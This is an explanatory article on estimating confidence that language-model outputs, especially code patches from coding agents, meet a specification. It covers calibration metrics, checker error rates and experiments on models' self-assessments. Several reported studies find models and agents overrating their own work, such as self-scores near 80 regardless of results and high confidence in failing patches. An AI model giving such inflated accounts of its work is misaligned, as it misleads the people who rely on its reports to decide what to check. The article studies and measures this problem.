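# Stating confidence that an open-ended output meets a specification

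## What it means to be confident that an output meets a specification

A language model is a computer program that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. People use language models to write software, plans, mathematical proofs and research reports. The models make mistakes, so anyone who relies on their output needs some idea of how far to trust it. Confidence estimation means attaching a probability to a model's output to help a person or another program decide whether to accept, check or discard the output.

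Researchers developed most methods for estimating confidence using questions with one right answer. If someone asks for the capital of France, the probability attached to "Paris" is the probability that Paris is the right answer. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) found in their survey, *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, that nearly all the existing work on language models developed around single questions of this kind. But many different programs can remove duplicates from a list. A user who asks for one wants to know whether the program they receive does what it should, and it makes little sense to ask how likely it is to be "the" program.

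The *specification* is the set of requirements an output must meet, whether the request states or implies them. An output is *acceptable* if it meets the specification. There may be one acceptable output, thousands or none.

### The acceptance function

Write x for the request and y for an output. The acceptance function A(x, y) equals 1 if y meets the specification in x, and 0 if it does not. Confidence in y is then the probability that A(x, y) = 1, given some body of evidence E:

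confidence = P( A(x, y) = 1 | E )

The definition of confidence should include the evidence it is based on. Once the request and the program are fixed, and provided the requirements are definite, the program either removes the duplicates or doesn't, so the probability describes what someone can tell from the evidence. For the same program, someone who has seen only the request might reasonably say 40%, someone who has read the program 70%, and someone who has run it on twenty lists 95%.

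The definition doesn't include a reference solution, which matters a good deal in practice. In *Calibration and Correctness of Language Models for Code*, Spiess, Gros and colleagues (2024) had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 fill in missing lines in 1,988 functions from open-source Python projects. They checked whether each line matched the original exactly and whether the project's tests still passed. About 33% of the lines passed the tests and about 24% matched the original. Roughly half of the lines that passed differed from what the human programmer had written, so they would have counted as errors if confidence had meant the probability of matching the original.

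A yes-or-no function cannot show that a long report is mostly right. *Calibrating Long-form Generations from Large Language Models* (2024) argues for treating correctness as a distribution over a range of scores instead. Another option is to keep the function and put the threshold into the specification ("at least nine of the ten claims have support in the cited source"), or to apply the function separately to each criterion of a marking rubric.

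### Why the probability of a text is a different quantity

At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software picks one. Multiplying the probabilities of the picked tokens gives P(y | x), the probability that the model would produce exactly the text y in response to the request x.

Suppose that 50 different programs all meet the specification equally well, and that the model gives each of them a probability of 0.02, less a sliver that goes to faulty programs. The likeliest program then has a probability of about 2%. Yet almost any program sampled from the model is acceptable. The probability of getting an acceptable sample is a sum over all possible texts,

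P(sample is acceptable) = Σ P(y | x) · A(x, y),

and the probability of any one text is a single term in it. A small term can simply mean that the model has many good ways to write the thing. A large term guarantees nothing either: a model that puts 0.9 on one faulty program attaches a high probability to its text and has at most a 10% chance of producing something acceptable.

In *Improving the Calibration of Confidence Scores in Text Generation*, Flores, Ernst and Cheung (2025) draw the same contrast between classification, where one high probability indicates confidence, and writing, where a confident model may spread its probability over several good sentences. They scored confidence by the shape of the probability distribution over the 100 most likely texts instead of the probability of the most likely one. Their scores tracked output quality better than earlier measures on six of nine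 datasets with BART and on four of nine with Flan-T5, both small models.

The product of the token probabilities is even harder to interpret for long outputs. A program of 200 tokens, each with a probability of 0.99, has a total probability of 13%, and one of 2,000 tokens has a total probability of about two in a billion. Researchers therefore often average the token probabilities instead of multiplying them. The average does not shrink with length, but it is not the probability of any event, so a mean token probability of 0.95 does not mean the program has a 95% chance of working. *Factual Confidence of LLMs*, a 2024 comparison of confidence estimators, treats sequence probability as confidence in how a claim is worded, whereas the user needs confidence in the claim itself.

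In *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation*, Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026) tested whether the average is useful for programs, using four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The tasks came from three Python collections with test suites: HumanEval+ (164 short functions), MBPP+ (378 introductory problems) and BigCodeBench (1,140 tasks that draw on many software libraries). The table shows the mean token probability, first for programs that passed the tests and then for programs that failed.

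| Model | HumanEval+ (pass / fail) | MBPP+ (pass / fail) | BigCodeBench (pass / fail) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama | 0.962 / 0.956 | 0.925 / 0.919 | 0.943 / 0.956 |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 0.951 / 0.943 | 0.944 / 0.938 | 0.913 / 0.909 |
| OpenCoder | 0.956 / 0.948 | 0.924 / 0.922 | 0.936 / 0.934 |
| QwenCoder | 0.947 / 0.935 | 0.901 / 0.881 | 0.897 / 0.920 |

Chance would rarely produce several of the gaps on the two easier collections, but the gaps are smaller than the ordinary variation from one program to the next. On BigCodeBench, two of the models had higher confidence on their failures. A pair of programs that CodeLlama wrote for one task in the study helps explain the overlap. The task requires comparing all pairs of elements in a list. The correct program does this, while the faulty one compares only neighbours, though every token in it is ordinary Python.

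A practical test of confidence is to keep only the most confident programs and see whether the pass rate rises. When Rathnasuriya and Yang kept the most confident tenth on MBPP+, the pass rate rose from 46% to 66% for CodeLlama but stayed at 71% for OpenCoder. On BigCodeBench, none of the programs in CodeLlama's most confident tenth (about 114) passed, and the same was true of QwenCoder.

Averaging may hide a few informative tokens among many routine ones, so several researchers have looked at the least confident tokens instead. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) found that the single lowest token probability ranked code revisions better than scores for the whole sequence. The rank correlations with correctness were still only 0.00 to 0.45, depending on the model, the task and the definition of correctness. In the BigCodeBench results,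 the least confident tenth of CodeLlama's tokens, like the average, scored higher in failing programs (0.730) than in passing ones (0.602).

These figures come from small models writing one program at a time, and they may not hold for larger models or for systems that run and revise their code. There is some evidence that the built-in probabilities are more informative once texts with the same content are pooled. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) reports that base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions, are well calibrated over the meanings of their answers. When a given share of samples express the same answer, that answer is right in about the same share of cases. In the example of the 50 programs, pooling would add up their 50 small probabilities. With real programs, someone must first establish which ones behave alike, and a model can also repeat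 the same mistake across many samples.

### Three claims that go by the name of confidence

"I am 90% confident" can refer to a finished output, to a system that has yet to produce one, or to a collection of outputs. The three probabilities can differ widely for the same request.

If a system meets a specification in 30% of its attempts, the probability that its next program will be acceptable is 30% before it writes anything. Once the program is written, it is evidence, and a careful reader might put the probability at 5% or 90%. If the reader's judgements are sound, they average 30% over many attempts. If the system makes ten independent attempts, the probability that at least one program is acceptable is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. But before anyone reads them, each program still has a 30% probability of being acceptable, and nobody knows which one to use.

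Assuming that attempts fail independently can overstate the chance that at least one is correct. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) examined repeated attempts at 128 competition mathematics problems by Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model that solved the average problem 27% of the time. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would include a correct one 96% of the time. The measured figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the problems however often it tried. Different systems also tend to fail on the same problems. All 175 systems whose results Iyengar collected had failed on the same 26 of the 500 software problems in a standard benchmark.

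With thousands of attempts per problem, the chance that at least one was correct reached 98%, but submitting the most common answer succeeded on only about 43% of the problems. The probability that the whole procedure succeeds is the probability that a correct candidate exists times the probability of selecting it when it does, so it can be low even when a correct candidate almost certainly exists. Some methods can guarantee, at a chosen error rate, that a set contains an acceptable output, but someone still has to select one from the set.

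The code study has measurements relevant to each of these claims. Rathnasuriya and Yang computed some scores from the request alone, so those scores can only reflect how likely the system is to succeed. The token averages in the table above apply to finished programs. When they sampled 50 programs from CodeLlama for each of the 378 MBPP+ tasks, no program passed for roughly 90 tasks. The set therefore contained at least one passing program for about 76% of tasks, compared with a 46% pass rate for single attempts.

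Multiplying the confidences for each step of a plan can give the wrong confidence for the whole plan, as Lin and colleagues show with a coin example. Suppose a plan has two steps that each succeed half the time, so 50% is the right confidence for each. If both steps succeed when a coin lands heads, the plan succeeds half the time. If one step needs heads and the other needs tails, the plan never succeeds, yet multiplying gives 25% in both cases. Confidence in a whole output therefore requires either evidence about how often errors in its parts occur together or a direct comparison of forecasts for whole outputs with the actual results.

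### Scoring a set of forecasts

A single forecast that an output is 70% likely to be acceptable can't be shown to be wrong, because either result is consistent with it. Only a collection of forecasts can be tested. The table below gives invented forecasts for ten programs. The stated confidence is 90% for five of them and 50% for the other five. Four of the ten programs turn out to be acceptable, so the *base rate* is 40%. The last two columns give alternative forecasts for the same programs.

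| Program | Acceptable? | Stated confidence | After recalibration | Always the base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 90% | 60% | 40% |
| 2 | yes | 90% | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | yes | 90% | 60% | 40% |
| 4 | no | 90% | 60% | 40% |
| 5 | no | 90% | 60% | 40% |
| 6 | yes | 50% | 20% | 40% |
| 7 | no | 50% | 20% | 40% |
| 8 | no | 50% | 20% | 40% |
| 9 | no | 50% | 20% | 40% |
| 10 | no | 50% | 20% | 40% |
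| *ECE* | | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| *Brier score* | | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| *AUROC* | | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.50 |

*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Of the programs given a 90% chance of being acceptable, 60% were; of those given a 50% chance, 20% were. The forecasts are 30 percentage points too high in both bands. The *expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of programs in each band. Here it is 0.30.

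*Discrimination* is how well the confidences rank acceptable outputs above unacceptable ones, regardless of their exact values. It is usually measured by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen acceptable output received a higher confidence than a randomly chosen unacceptable one, with ties counting half. Four acceptable and six unacceptable outputs make 24 pairs. If the acceptable output has the higher confidence in 12 pairs, the two tie in 10, and the unacceptable output has the higher confidence in 2, AUROC is (12 + 5) / 24, or 0.71. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

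The *Brier score* is the mean squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting an acceptable program as 1 and an unacceptable one as 0. A lower score is better. The score depends on both calibration and discrimination. Program 4, which failed despite a 90% forecast of success, contributes 0.81, while program 1 contributes 0.01.

*Recalibration* means adjusting the stated probabilities by a rule fitted to past outcomes. In this example the rule turns 90% into 60% and 50% into 20%. The ECE falls to zero and the Brier score from 0.29 to 0.20. The AUROC stays where it was, because the rule changed the numbers without changing their order. (Fitting the rule to the same ten programs that then score it is cheating, of course. In practice the rule comes from earlier cases.)

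The last column gives the base rate, 40%, for all ten programs. It is perfectly calibrated, since 40% of the programs are acceptable. That figure is useful to someone deciding whether to buy the system, but it doesn't help someone with time to follow up only five of the ten programs decide which five to pick. Picking the five with the higher stated confidence yields three acceptable programs, while choosing five at random would yield two on average, even though those stated confidences are badly calibrated.

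A low ECE is therefore weak evidence on its own, and Spiess and colleagues recommend a comparison with a constant forecast of the base rate. If the base rate is p, the constant forecast has a Brier score of p(1 − p), which is 0.24 here. The *skill score* is the proportion by which a set of forecasts improves on the constant forecast's Brier score. In the table, the original forecasts have a skill score of −0.21, which is worse than the constant forecast, and the recalibrated forecasts have a skill score of +0.17. Lin and colleagues also point out that ECE depends on how the analyst draws the bands, and that a different choice can change which of two methods looks better.

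Published results show why a forecast should be compared with a constant forecast of the base rate. Across their code experiments, Spiess and colleagues cut the average ECE from 0.32 to 0.03 with Platt scaling, a recalibration rule that fits an S-shaped curve to past outcomes. Part of that gain did not reflect any better ability to distinguish correct outputs from incorrect ones. When a score has no relation to correctness, the fitted curve goes flat and moves every forecast to the base rate, an effect they call "bucket collapse". Rathnasuriya and Yang found an extreme case with CodeLlama on BigCodeBench, where recalibrating the mean token probability lowered the Brier score from 0.856 to 0.061. The model passed only 6.5% of the tasks, and a constant forecast of 6.5% also scores about 0.061, so the skill was 0.001.

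A fitted rule may also fail when the task changes. Spiess and colleagues fitted a rule on single-line completions and then applied it to writing whole functions. Its average expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.54, compared with 0.08 for a rule fitted on whole functions.

Recalibration cannot add discrimination, so the AUROC of the raw signal sets the limit. Rathnasuriya and Yang tried 17 signals on HumanEval+ and MBPP+. The best signal varied by model and collection, and its AUROC was between 0.60 and 0.70. Results are somewhat better for larger models. In *Functional Entropy*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) tested five models from OpenAI and Google, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 1,711 problems in Python, Java and SQL. Scores from token probabilities had AUROCs from 0.52, close to guessing, to 0.80. They also sampled several programs per problem, had a language model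 judge which ones did the same thing, and used the degree of agreement as a score. Its AUROC was 0.83 to 0.87 on Python but only 0.62 to 0.70 on Java. A model's output therefore contains usable information about correctness, with more of it in the behaviour of several programs than in the token probabilities of one.

### What a pass from a checker is worth

All these scores depend on knowing whether each output met the specification, but the acceptance function cannot be looked up. In practice, the outcomes come from a *checker*, which may be a test suite, a proof checker, a human reader or another model. The checker stands in for the specification, and it can accept outputs that violate the specification or reject outputs that meet it. A test suite that doesn't include an empty list will pass a program that crashes only on empty lists. Spiess and colleagues found the opposite error in completions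 that were identical to the original code but failed the tests because of network conditions or the order in which the tests ran.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the value of a pass. Let p be the base rate, T the share of acceptable outputs that the checker passes, and F the share of unacceptable outputs that it passes. Then

P(acceptable | pass) = pT / ( pT + (1 − p)F ).

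When most outputs are unacceptable, the confidence that a pass justifies depends mainly on how often the checker passes bad outputs. Suppose 30% of outputs are acceptable (p), and the checker passes 95% of acceptable outputs (T) and 20% of unacceptable ones (F). Out of 1,000 outputs, 285 of the 300 acceptable ones pass, and so do 140 of the 700 unacceptable ones. An output that passes therefore has a 285 in 425 chance of being acceptable, or about 67%. If F fell to 2%, the false passes would drop from 140 to 14, and the chance would rise to 285 in 299, or about 95%. Raising T to 100% while F stayed at 20% would increase it only to 68%.

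A forecast for the particular output can replace the base rate in the formula. A well-calibrated confidence of 60% in a program before testing would rise to about 88% after the program passes the weaker checker, provided the checker's error rates are the same for programs at that confidence level as for the rest.

Measured error rates are often far from those of a strict checker. Iyengar analysed the verdicts of eight language models judging mathematics answers. On average, they accepted 93.1% of the right answers and 50.7% of the wrong ones. At a base rate of 30%, acceptance by such a judge would raise the probability that an answer is right only to 44%. The rate of false passes also depends on who wrote the output. The original HumanEval tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those by GPT-4o, with the larger HumanEval+ test suite used to determine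 which programs were wrong. A stronger model gets more right, which raises p, but its remaining errors are harder to catch, so an F measured on an older model may be far off for a newer one.

A second pass also adds less than the first if the checker tends to repeat its errors. In the example above, two passes from the weaker checker would raise confidence from 30% to about 91% if its errors on the two runs were independent. If it errs on the same programs every time, the second pass adds nothing and the figure stays at 67%. The judges in Iyengar's data were closer to the second case on the mathematics problems, since a third of all the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight judges. Taking a majority of nine verdicts raised the acceptance of right answers from 93.1% to 95.5% and of wrong ones from 50.7% to 53.4%, so a pass was no stronger evidence than before. The same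 procedure did help on a collection of hard science questions, because the majority rejected more of the wrong answers.

Someone with a better checker can skip the formula and count how many of the outputs that passed the first check also pass the better one. In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8, a model from Anthropic, 500 real problem reports from open-source Python projects. Its patches passed the benchmark's hidden tests in 85.0% of cases. An auditing model then looked for inputs on which each passing patch behaved differently from the developers' own fix, and patches for 58.2% of the 500 reports survived this audit. Passing the hidden tests therefore justified about 68% confidence that a patch was correct. That figure could be too low, because a patch may differ from the developers' fix in a way the report left open and still be acceptable, or too high,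 because the audit may have missed some faults. *UTBoost* (2025) had already used additional tests to find 92 wrong patches that the same benchmark's original tests had passed.

A proof checker comes as close as anything to an F of zero, because it accepts a program only with a complete proof that the program satisfies a formal statement on every permitted input. But the user's request was in English, and Ma and colleagues state that nothing can guarantee that a formal specification matches an informal intention. When they asked the same model to write the formal specification from the problem report, only 56% passed an audit. Most of the failures omitted part of the behaviour that the report required, so a program could satisfy such a specification on every input and still not solve the reported problem.

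## Coding agents asked whether their own patches work

Proofs and thorough test suites take effort to produce, so people often ask the model that wrote a program whether it is correct instead. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) gave this question a standard form in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They showed a model a task and one of its own answers, and asked whether the answer was "(A) True" or "(B) False". They used the probability that the model assigned to "(A)" as its confidence. Their tasks included HumanEval's short Python functions.

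With no examples in the prompt, these probabilities were poorly calibrated and mostly lay near 50%. Adding 20 examples with known outcomes made them much better calibrated but improved AUROC less. Answers that the largest model rated above 50% were still correct far more often than its answers in general. Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict from the question alone whether they would answer it correctly. For Python functions, the AUROC of these predictions was 0.69 when the training used only trivia questions and 0.88 when it included Python problems.

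Self-checks are easier when many of the wrong programs are obviously broken. In *The Counterfeit Conundrum*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2024) excluded those and kept only wrong programs that pass a weak check, such as a tenth of the HumanEval+ tests. They then asked models to tell these programs from an equal number of correct ones. CodeLlama, DeepSeek-Coder and GPT-3.5 were right about 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and most of their errors were accepting wrong programs. GPT-4 reached about 80%. The models did no worse on their own programs than on those of other models. When asked for the output of a wrong program on a given input, the weaker models often gave the output that a correct program would have produced.

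The calibration study by Spiess and colleagues compared the True/False question with a request for a number. GPT-3.5's stated numbers had negative skill scores on all the tasks. When only the probability on the words "True" and "False" was counted, recalibration raised the True/False answers' skill score to 0.14 on HumanEval and 0.11 on MBPP. The stated numbers' skill score was about zero after recalibration. For filling in missing lines of real projects, neither kind of answer had any skill after recalibration, but adding examples of similar completions to the prompt raised the skill score to 0.15.

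### One hundred tasks, with estimates before, during and after

All of these programs were short, and the models wrote them in one go. A *coding agent* is a language model inside a program that lets it search files, run commands and edit code over many steps. It usually produces a *patch*, a set of changes to an existing project. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) drew 100 tasks at random from SWE-bench Pro, a collection of software tasks whose solutions change an average of 107 lines across four files. Three agents, built on OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, attempted the tasks. A patch counted as a success if it passed SWE-bench Pro's tests.

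For each attempt, a separate agent built on the same model estimated the probability of success. The model therefore stayed fixed while the evidence changed:

| When | What the estimating agent could see | What the prompt asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Before the work | The task description, the original code and its version history | Explore the code, then estimate the chance of success |
| After 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps | The working agent's progress so far | Judge whether the approach is sound, look for signs of confusion, then estimate |
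| After the work | The task description, the patch and the code with the patch applied | Review the patch, then estimate the chance that it is correct |
| After the work, seeking bugs | The same as in the ordinary review | Find edge cases, failure modes and gaps, then estimate |

All the estimating agents had read-only access to the code, so they could not see test results. The estimate made before the work is a forecast about the system, while the two reviews made afterwards are forecasts about one patch.

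The next table gives the mean estimate and the AUROC at each stage.

| Stage | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 70% / 0.62 | 99% / 0.53 | 64% / 0.64 |
| 25% of steps | 67% / 0.53 | 87% / 0.49 | 58% / 0.62 |
| 50% of steps | 63% / 0.51 | 80% / 0.64 | 37% / 0.52 |
| 75% of steps | 47% / 0.53 | 67% / 0.64 | 17% / 0.52 |
| Ordinary review | 73% / 0.58 | 77% / 0.51 | 61% / 0.55 |
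| Bug-seeking review | 61% / 0.55 | 62% / 0.57 | 47% / 0.64 |
| *Tasks solved* | *35%* | *22%* | *27%* |

After an ordinary review, the estimates were at least twice the success rate for all three models. The errors were mostly overestimates. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed attempts were 70% or higher, while 11% of the estimates for successful attempts were below 30%. Always forecasting each model's success rate would have given Brier scores of 0.23 for GPT-5.2-Codex, 0.17 for Gemini and 0.20 for Claude. The ordinary reviews scored 0.40, 0.65 and 0.36. The bug-seeking reviews did better, at 0.31, 0.51 and 0.26, but were still worse than the constant forecasts.

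The agents' confidence also did little to separate working patches from failing ones, though 100 tasks are too few to measure this precisely. For the ordinary review, the 95% confidence interval for AUROC was 0.46 to 0.70 for GPT-5.2-Codex and 0.42 to 0.67 for Claude. Both intervals include 0.5, the value expected from guessing.

All three models had a slightly higher AUROC before the work than in the ordinary review afterwards, although the later reviewer had a finished patch to read. The interval before the work was 0.50 to 0.75 for GPT-5.2-Codex and 0.49 to 0.78 for Claude. None of the differences is statistically significant, and the agreement between the models is weaker evidence than three separate replications would be, because they all worked on the same 100 tasks. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch distracts the reviewer from what made the task hard. In one of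 their examples, the browser qutebrowser needed to support a new dark-mode setting. Before the work, the estimate was 45%, with a note that the main risk was finding the exact name that the underlying browser engine uses for the setting. The reviewer of the finished patch wrote that the logic "seems sound" and gave 82%, but the patch failed.

### Falling confidence during the work

The estimates fell as the work went on. Claude's mean went from 58% at the first checkpoint to 17% at the last, then was 61% in the ordinary review of the finished patches. The average estimates for successful and failed attempts stayed within five percentage points of each other, so the decline gave little basis for stopping failing attempts early. The size of Claude's drop was weakly related to the outcome, but in the wrong direction, averaging 46 points for successful attempts and 38 for failed ones.

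These checkpoints also produced some of the lowest calibration errors in the study. GPT-5.2-Codex had an expected calibration error of 0.19 at the 75% mark, and Claude had the same at the halfway mark, lower than either model's error in any review of a finished patch. But their confidence barely separated successes from failures, with AUROCs of 0.53 and 0.52 at those points, where 0.5 is chance. The calibration errors were low because average confidence, which had started too high, had fallen close to the success rate. Claude's average later fell too low.

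An earlier experiment found a different pattern. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) ran ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, an older and easier collection of software problems. After every tool call, they asked the model to estimate its own probability of success. All ten models were overconfident. Every Claude Sonnet model's estimates rose as it worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident. The Sonnet models' confidence rose faster on tasks they eventually solved than on tasks they eventually failed, so their AUROC improved at first. It then fell below its starting value as confidence on the failed tasks caught up.

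The two experiments used different models and tasks, so the cause of the disagreement is uncertain. The wording of the question may have contributed, because Kaddour and colleagues had a separate agent assess someone else's unfinished work and look for signs of confusion, and most unfinished work contains some. In either experiment, a user who stopped an agent whenever its confidence fell below a fixed level would mostly be responding to how far the work had progressed.

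### Whether looking for bugs adds information

A patch for Open Library, an online book catalogue, illustrates the case for a bug-seeking review. The task was to make an identifier available in search results. The patch added one line, putting the identifier on the list of fields the site fetches from its search index. The ordinary reviewer noted that the site lists its other identifiers in the same way and gave the patch an 85% chance of being correct. The bug-seeking reviewer also checked the function that assembles the response. That function didn't include the new field, so the site would fetch the identifier and then leave it out of the results. This reviewer gave the patch a 25% chance, and it failed.

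A search for bugs doesn't always turn out like this. Another patch in the study also failed, but confidence in it was 92% in the ordinary review and 85% in the bug-seeking review, which mentioned minor concerns that it said did not affect the main use.

Bug-seeking reviews gave lower estimates on average for all three models, and there are two possible reasons. A reviewer may find real faults, in which case the estimates should fall further for failing patches than for working ones. Or the prompt may simply make the model gloomier about everything, which would improve calibration here but not discrimination. Kaddour and colleagues separated the two by taking the difference between the ordinary and bug-seeking estimates for each patch, then averaging it over working and failing patches:

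| Model | Drop for working patches | Drop for failing patches | AUROC, ordinary → bug-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 11 points | 12 points | 0.58 → 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 points | 18 points | 0.51 → 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 points | 16 points | 0.55 → 0.64 |

For GPT-5.2-Codex, the bug-seeking prompt lowered all the confidence estimates by about the same amount. Recalibration makes this kind of correction better and adds no cost per patch. Platt scaling of the ordinary estimates reduced the expected calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01, while the bug-seeking prompt reduced it only to 0.30. For the other two models, the estimates fell more on failing patches, as expected if the reviewers found real faults, but chance could explain the differences (p = 0.18 for Gemini and 0.09 for Claude). The interval for Claude's AUROC with the bug-seeking prompt was 0.51 to 0.76, which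 barely excludes the 0.5 expected from guessing. Across the study, the bug-seeking review took nearly twice as many steps as the ordinary one and cost $0.52 per patch instead of $0.23.

### Deciding which patches to review

Suppose an engineer has 100 patches from GPT-5.2-Codex, of which 35 work. Before recalibration, the model typically estimates a 73% chance that a patch works, which might lead her to merge most of them unread. After recalibration, with an expected calibration error of 0.01, the estimates average 35%, so she knows that most of the patches are faulty.

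They do little to tell her which ones. If the scores of working and failing patches follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.58 implies that about nine in ten of the recalibrated forecasts lie between 25% and 47%. Suppose that reviewing a patch costs R, that missing a fault costs L, and that a review always finds the fault. Reviewing then pays when

(1 − p) · L > R,

where p is the probability that the patch works. For nearly all the patches, 1 − p lies between 0.53 and 0.75. If a review costs less than about half as much as a missed fault, she should review practically everything. If it costs more than three quarters as much, she should review practically nothing. The individual forecasts affect her decision only in the narrow range between.

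If she has time to review only 50 patches, she would catch 32 or 33 of the 65 faulty ones by choosing at random. Under the same assumption, she would catch about 35 by reviewing the 50 with the lowest confidence, leaving 30 faulty patches among the 50 she doesn't read. For GPT-5.2-Codex, taking the higher of the estimates from before and after the work gave the best AUROC, 0.68, and with that rule she would catch about 38. The rule also gave the worst calibration, but she could recalibrate the estimates. It was the best of several combinations tried on one set of 100 tasks, so it would probably do less well on new ones.

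Recalibration also requires patches with known outcomes. In the experiments by Spiess and colleagues, a fitted rule sometimes needed more than 64 labelled cases to beat the constant forecast, and it kept improving with hundreds more. A team that has tested that many patches already knows how often they succeed, and recalibration can add little more when the AUROC is this low.

Asking a different model doesn't obviously help. Before the work, all three models in the study gave estimates on the same side of 50% for 87 of the 100 tasks, and only 13% of those shared predictions were right. In a smaller test with 25 patches per comparison, the models did not consistently favour their own patches. GPT-5.2-Codex rated its own 23 points higher than Gemini's, but Gemini also rated GPT-5.2-Codex's higher than its own, by 19 points. GPT-5.2-Codex solved more of the tasks, so both gaps may partly reflect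 real differences in quality. Both models were overconfident about both sets of patches.

Lowering all of a model's stated probabilities can still help when the model has some ability to rank tasks and acts on a fixed threshold. Barkan and colleagues offered models a series of nine contracts for small Python tasks, paying $1 for a success and charging $1 for a failure. They chose the tasks so that each model could solve about half. The models' choices were roughly rational given their stated probabilities, but those probabilities were too high, so most models accepted too many contracts. After seeing some of its own failures, Claude Sonnet 3.5 became more selective and accepted about half the contracts. Its profits rose although its AUROC did not. GPT-4.1 also saw some of its own failures, but it kept accepting contracts nearly as often as before and earned about nothing.

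### Asking at the end of a long task

Stated confidence can discriminate better than it did for the coding agents. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had five open-weight models, from 27 billion to a trillion parameters, answer research questions by searching the web. The models stated their confidence at every step, on a scale from 0 to 100. For stated confidence and every measure based on token probabilities, the mean AUROC was at most 0.60 halfway through and still below 0.70 at the 90% mark. At the last step, the AUROC of stated confidence rose to 0.85.

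Li and colleagues attribute the late jump to changes of direction. An agent that is confident in one line of search may drop it a few steps later, in which case its earlier confidence has no bearing on the eventual answer. On the hardest English-language collection, 87% of attempts contained at least one such change, with an average of 8.5 per attempt. Confidence just before the last change had almost no relation to the outcome, but it became steadily more informative afterward.

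Most of these questions have one short answer, so they differ from open-ended work. The researchers also ran three of the models on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks that an agent completes by typing commands into a computer. On these tasks, the AUROC was 0.66 to 0.78 halfway through and 0.79 to 0.87 at the end. Agents changed direction less often than on the questions, perhaps because commands alter files, which commits the agent to an approach.

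These final figures are far above the 0.51 to 0.58 from the ordinary patch reviews. One plausible reason is that the agents in the later study had run commands and seen the output, while the patch reviewers could only read. The tasks and models also differed, and any model that can tell very easy tasks from very hard ones will get a high AUROC on a test that mixes them. No experiment has varied only whether the model can see results.

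The confidence estimates were still much too high. On the research questions, mean confidence halfway through was 77%, while the success rate was 31%. By the end, mean confidence had fallen to 65%, and the expected calibration error was 0.34. The estimates nevertheless ranked attempts well enough to help decide which to restart. Restarting an attempt whenever its final confidence was below 90% gave more correct answers for the same number of steps than interrupting attempts when their confidence dipped along the way.

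### Training agents to predict the outcome

Instead of correcting the estimates afterwards, a developer can reward an agent for good ones. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, did this with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, mainly in ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. At each step the agent chose an action and stated c, its confidence that it would eventually complete the chore. Once the game ended, with Y = 1 for success and 0 for failure, each step earned a reward that included the term

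1 − (c − Y)².

This score is one minus the Brier score for a single forecast. If the agent states confidence c and its true chance of success is p, its expected score is 1 − p(1 − p) − (c − p)², which is highest when c = p. An agent with a 20% chance of success averages 0.84 if it states 20% and 0.35 if it states 90%.

Four variants of this reward cut the expected calibration error from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, and the agent completed about as many chores as before. A control that rewarded only the correct format for stating confidence left the error unchanged. Hathidara points out that much of the gain came from learning the base rate. Only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful games, partly because failed games run longer. The agent's mean confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%. After training, the variants' Brier scores ranged from 0.044 to 0.054. A constant forecast of 5.7%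 would have scored 0.054, so the worst variant did no better than that forecast.

The first three steps of each game are a better test, because long failed games can't dominate the count. On these steps, the AUROC rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. Among the 10% of these steps with the highest confidence, the share from games that ended in success rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%.

An agent can get a good AUROC by recognising easy chores, which succeed more often than hard ones, without being able to tell whether a particular attempt is going well. To remove this effect, Hathidara compared successful and failed attempts at the same chore. On this comparison, the AUROC was 0.61 before training and between 0.59 and 0.66 after it, with no significant improvement. In TextWorld, another text game, training did improve this within-task measure, but only in the first few steps.

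Confidence that reflects only the difficulty of the task can help a team decide which problems to give to a coding agent and which to a person, but it can't help them choose between two patches for the same problem. Nobody has yet shown that the method works for agents writing software, where attempts are longer and the models are much larger.

### Newer models scoring their own programs

More capable models may err in a different direction. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) is mainly about how agents manage their time, but it also reports self-assessments on ProgramBench. In this benchmark, an agent receives a compiled program and its documentation and must write a new program that behaves the same way, without internet access. The official score is the percentage of hidden tests the new program passes.

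Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated their programs by about 20 points on average. They often gave themselves about 80 whatever the result, and their self-scores correlated little with the official scores. In a later experiment with newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol still overrated its work, with several self-scores in the mid-90s for programs that passed fewer than half the tests. Claude Opus 5 mostly underrated its work, typically by more than 10 points. It gave itself 86 for two programs that scored 99.5% and 96.7%.

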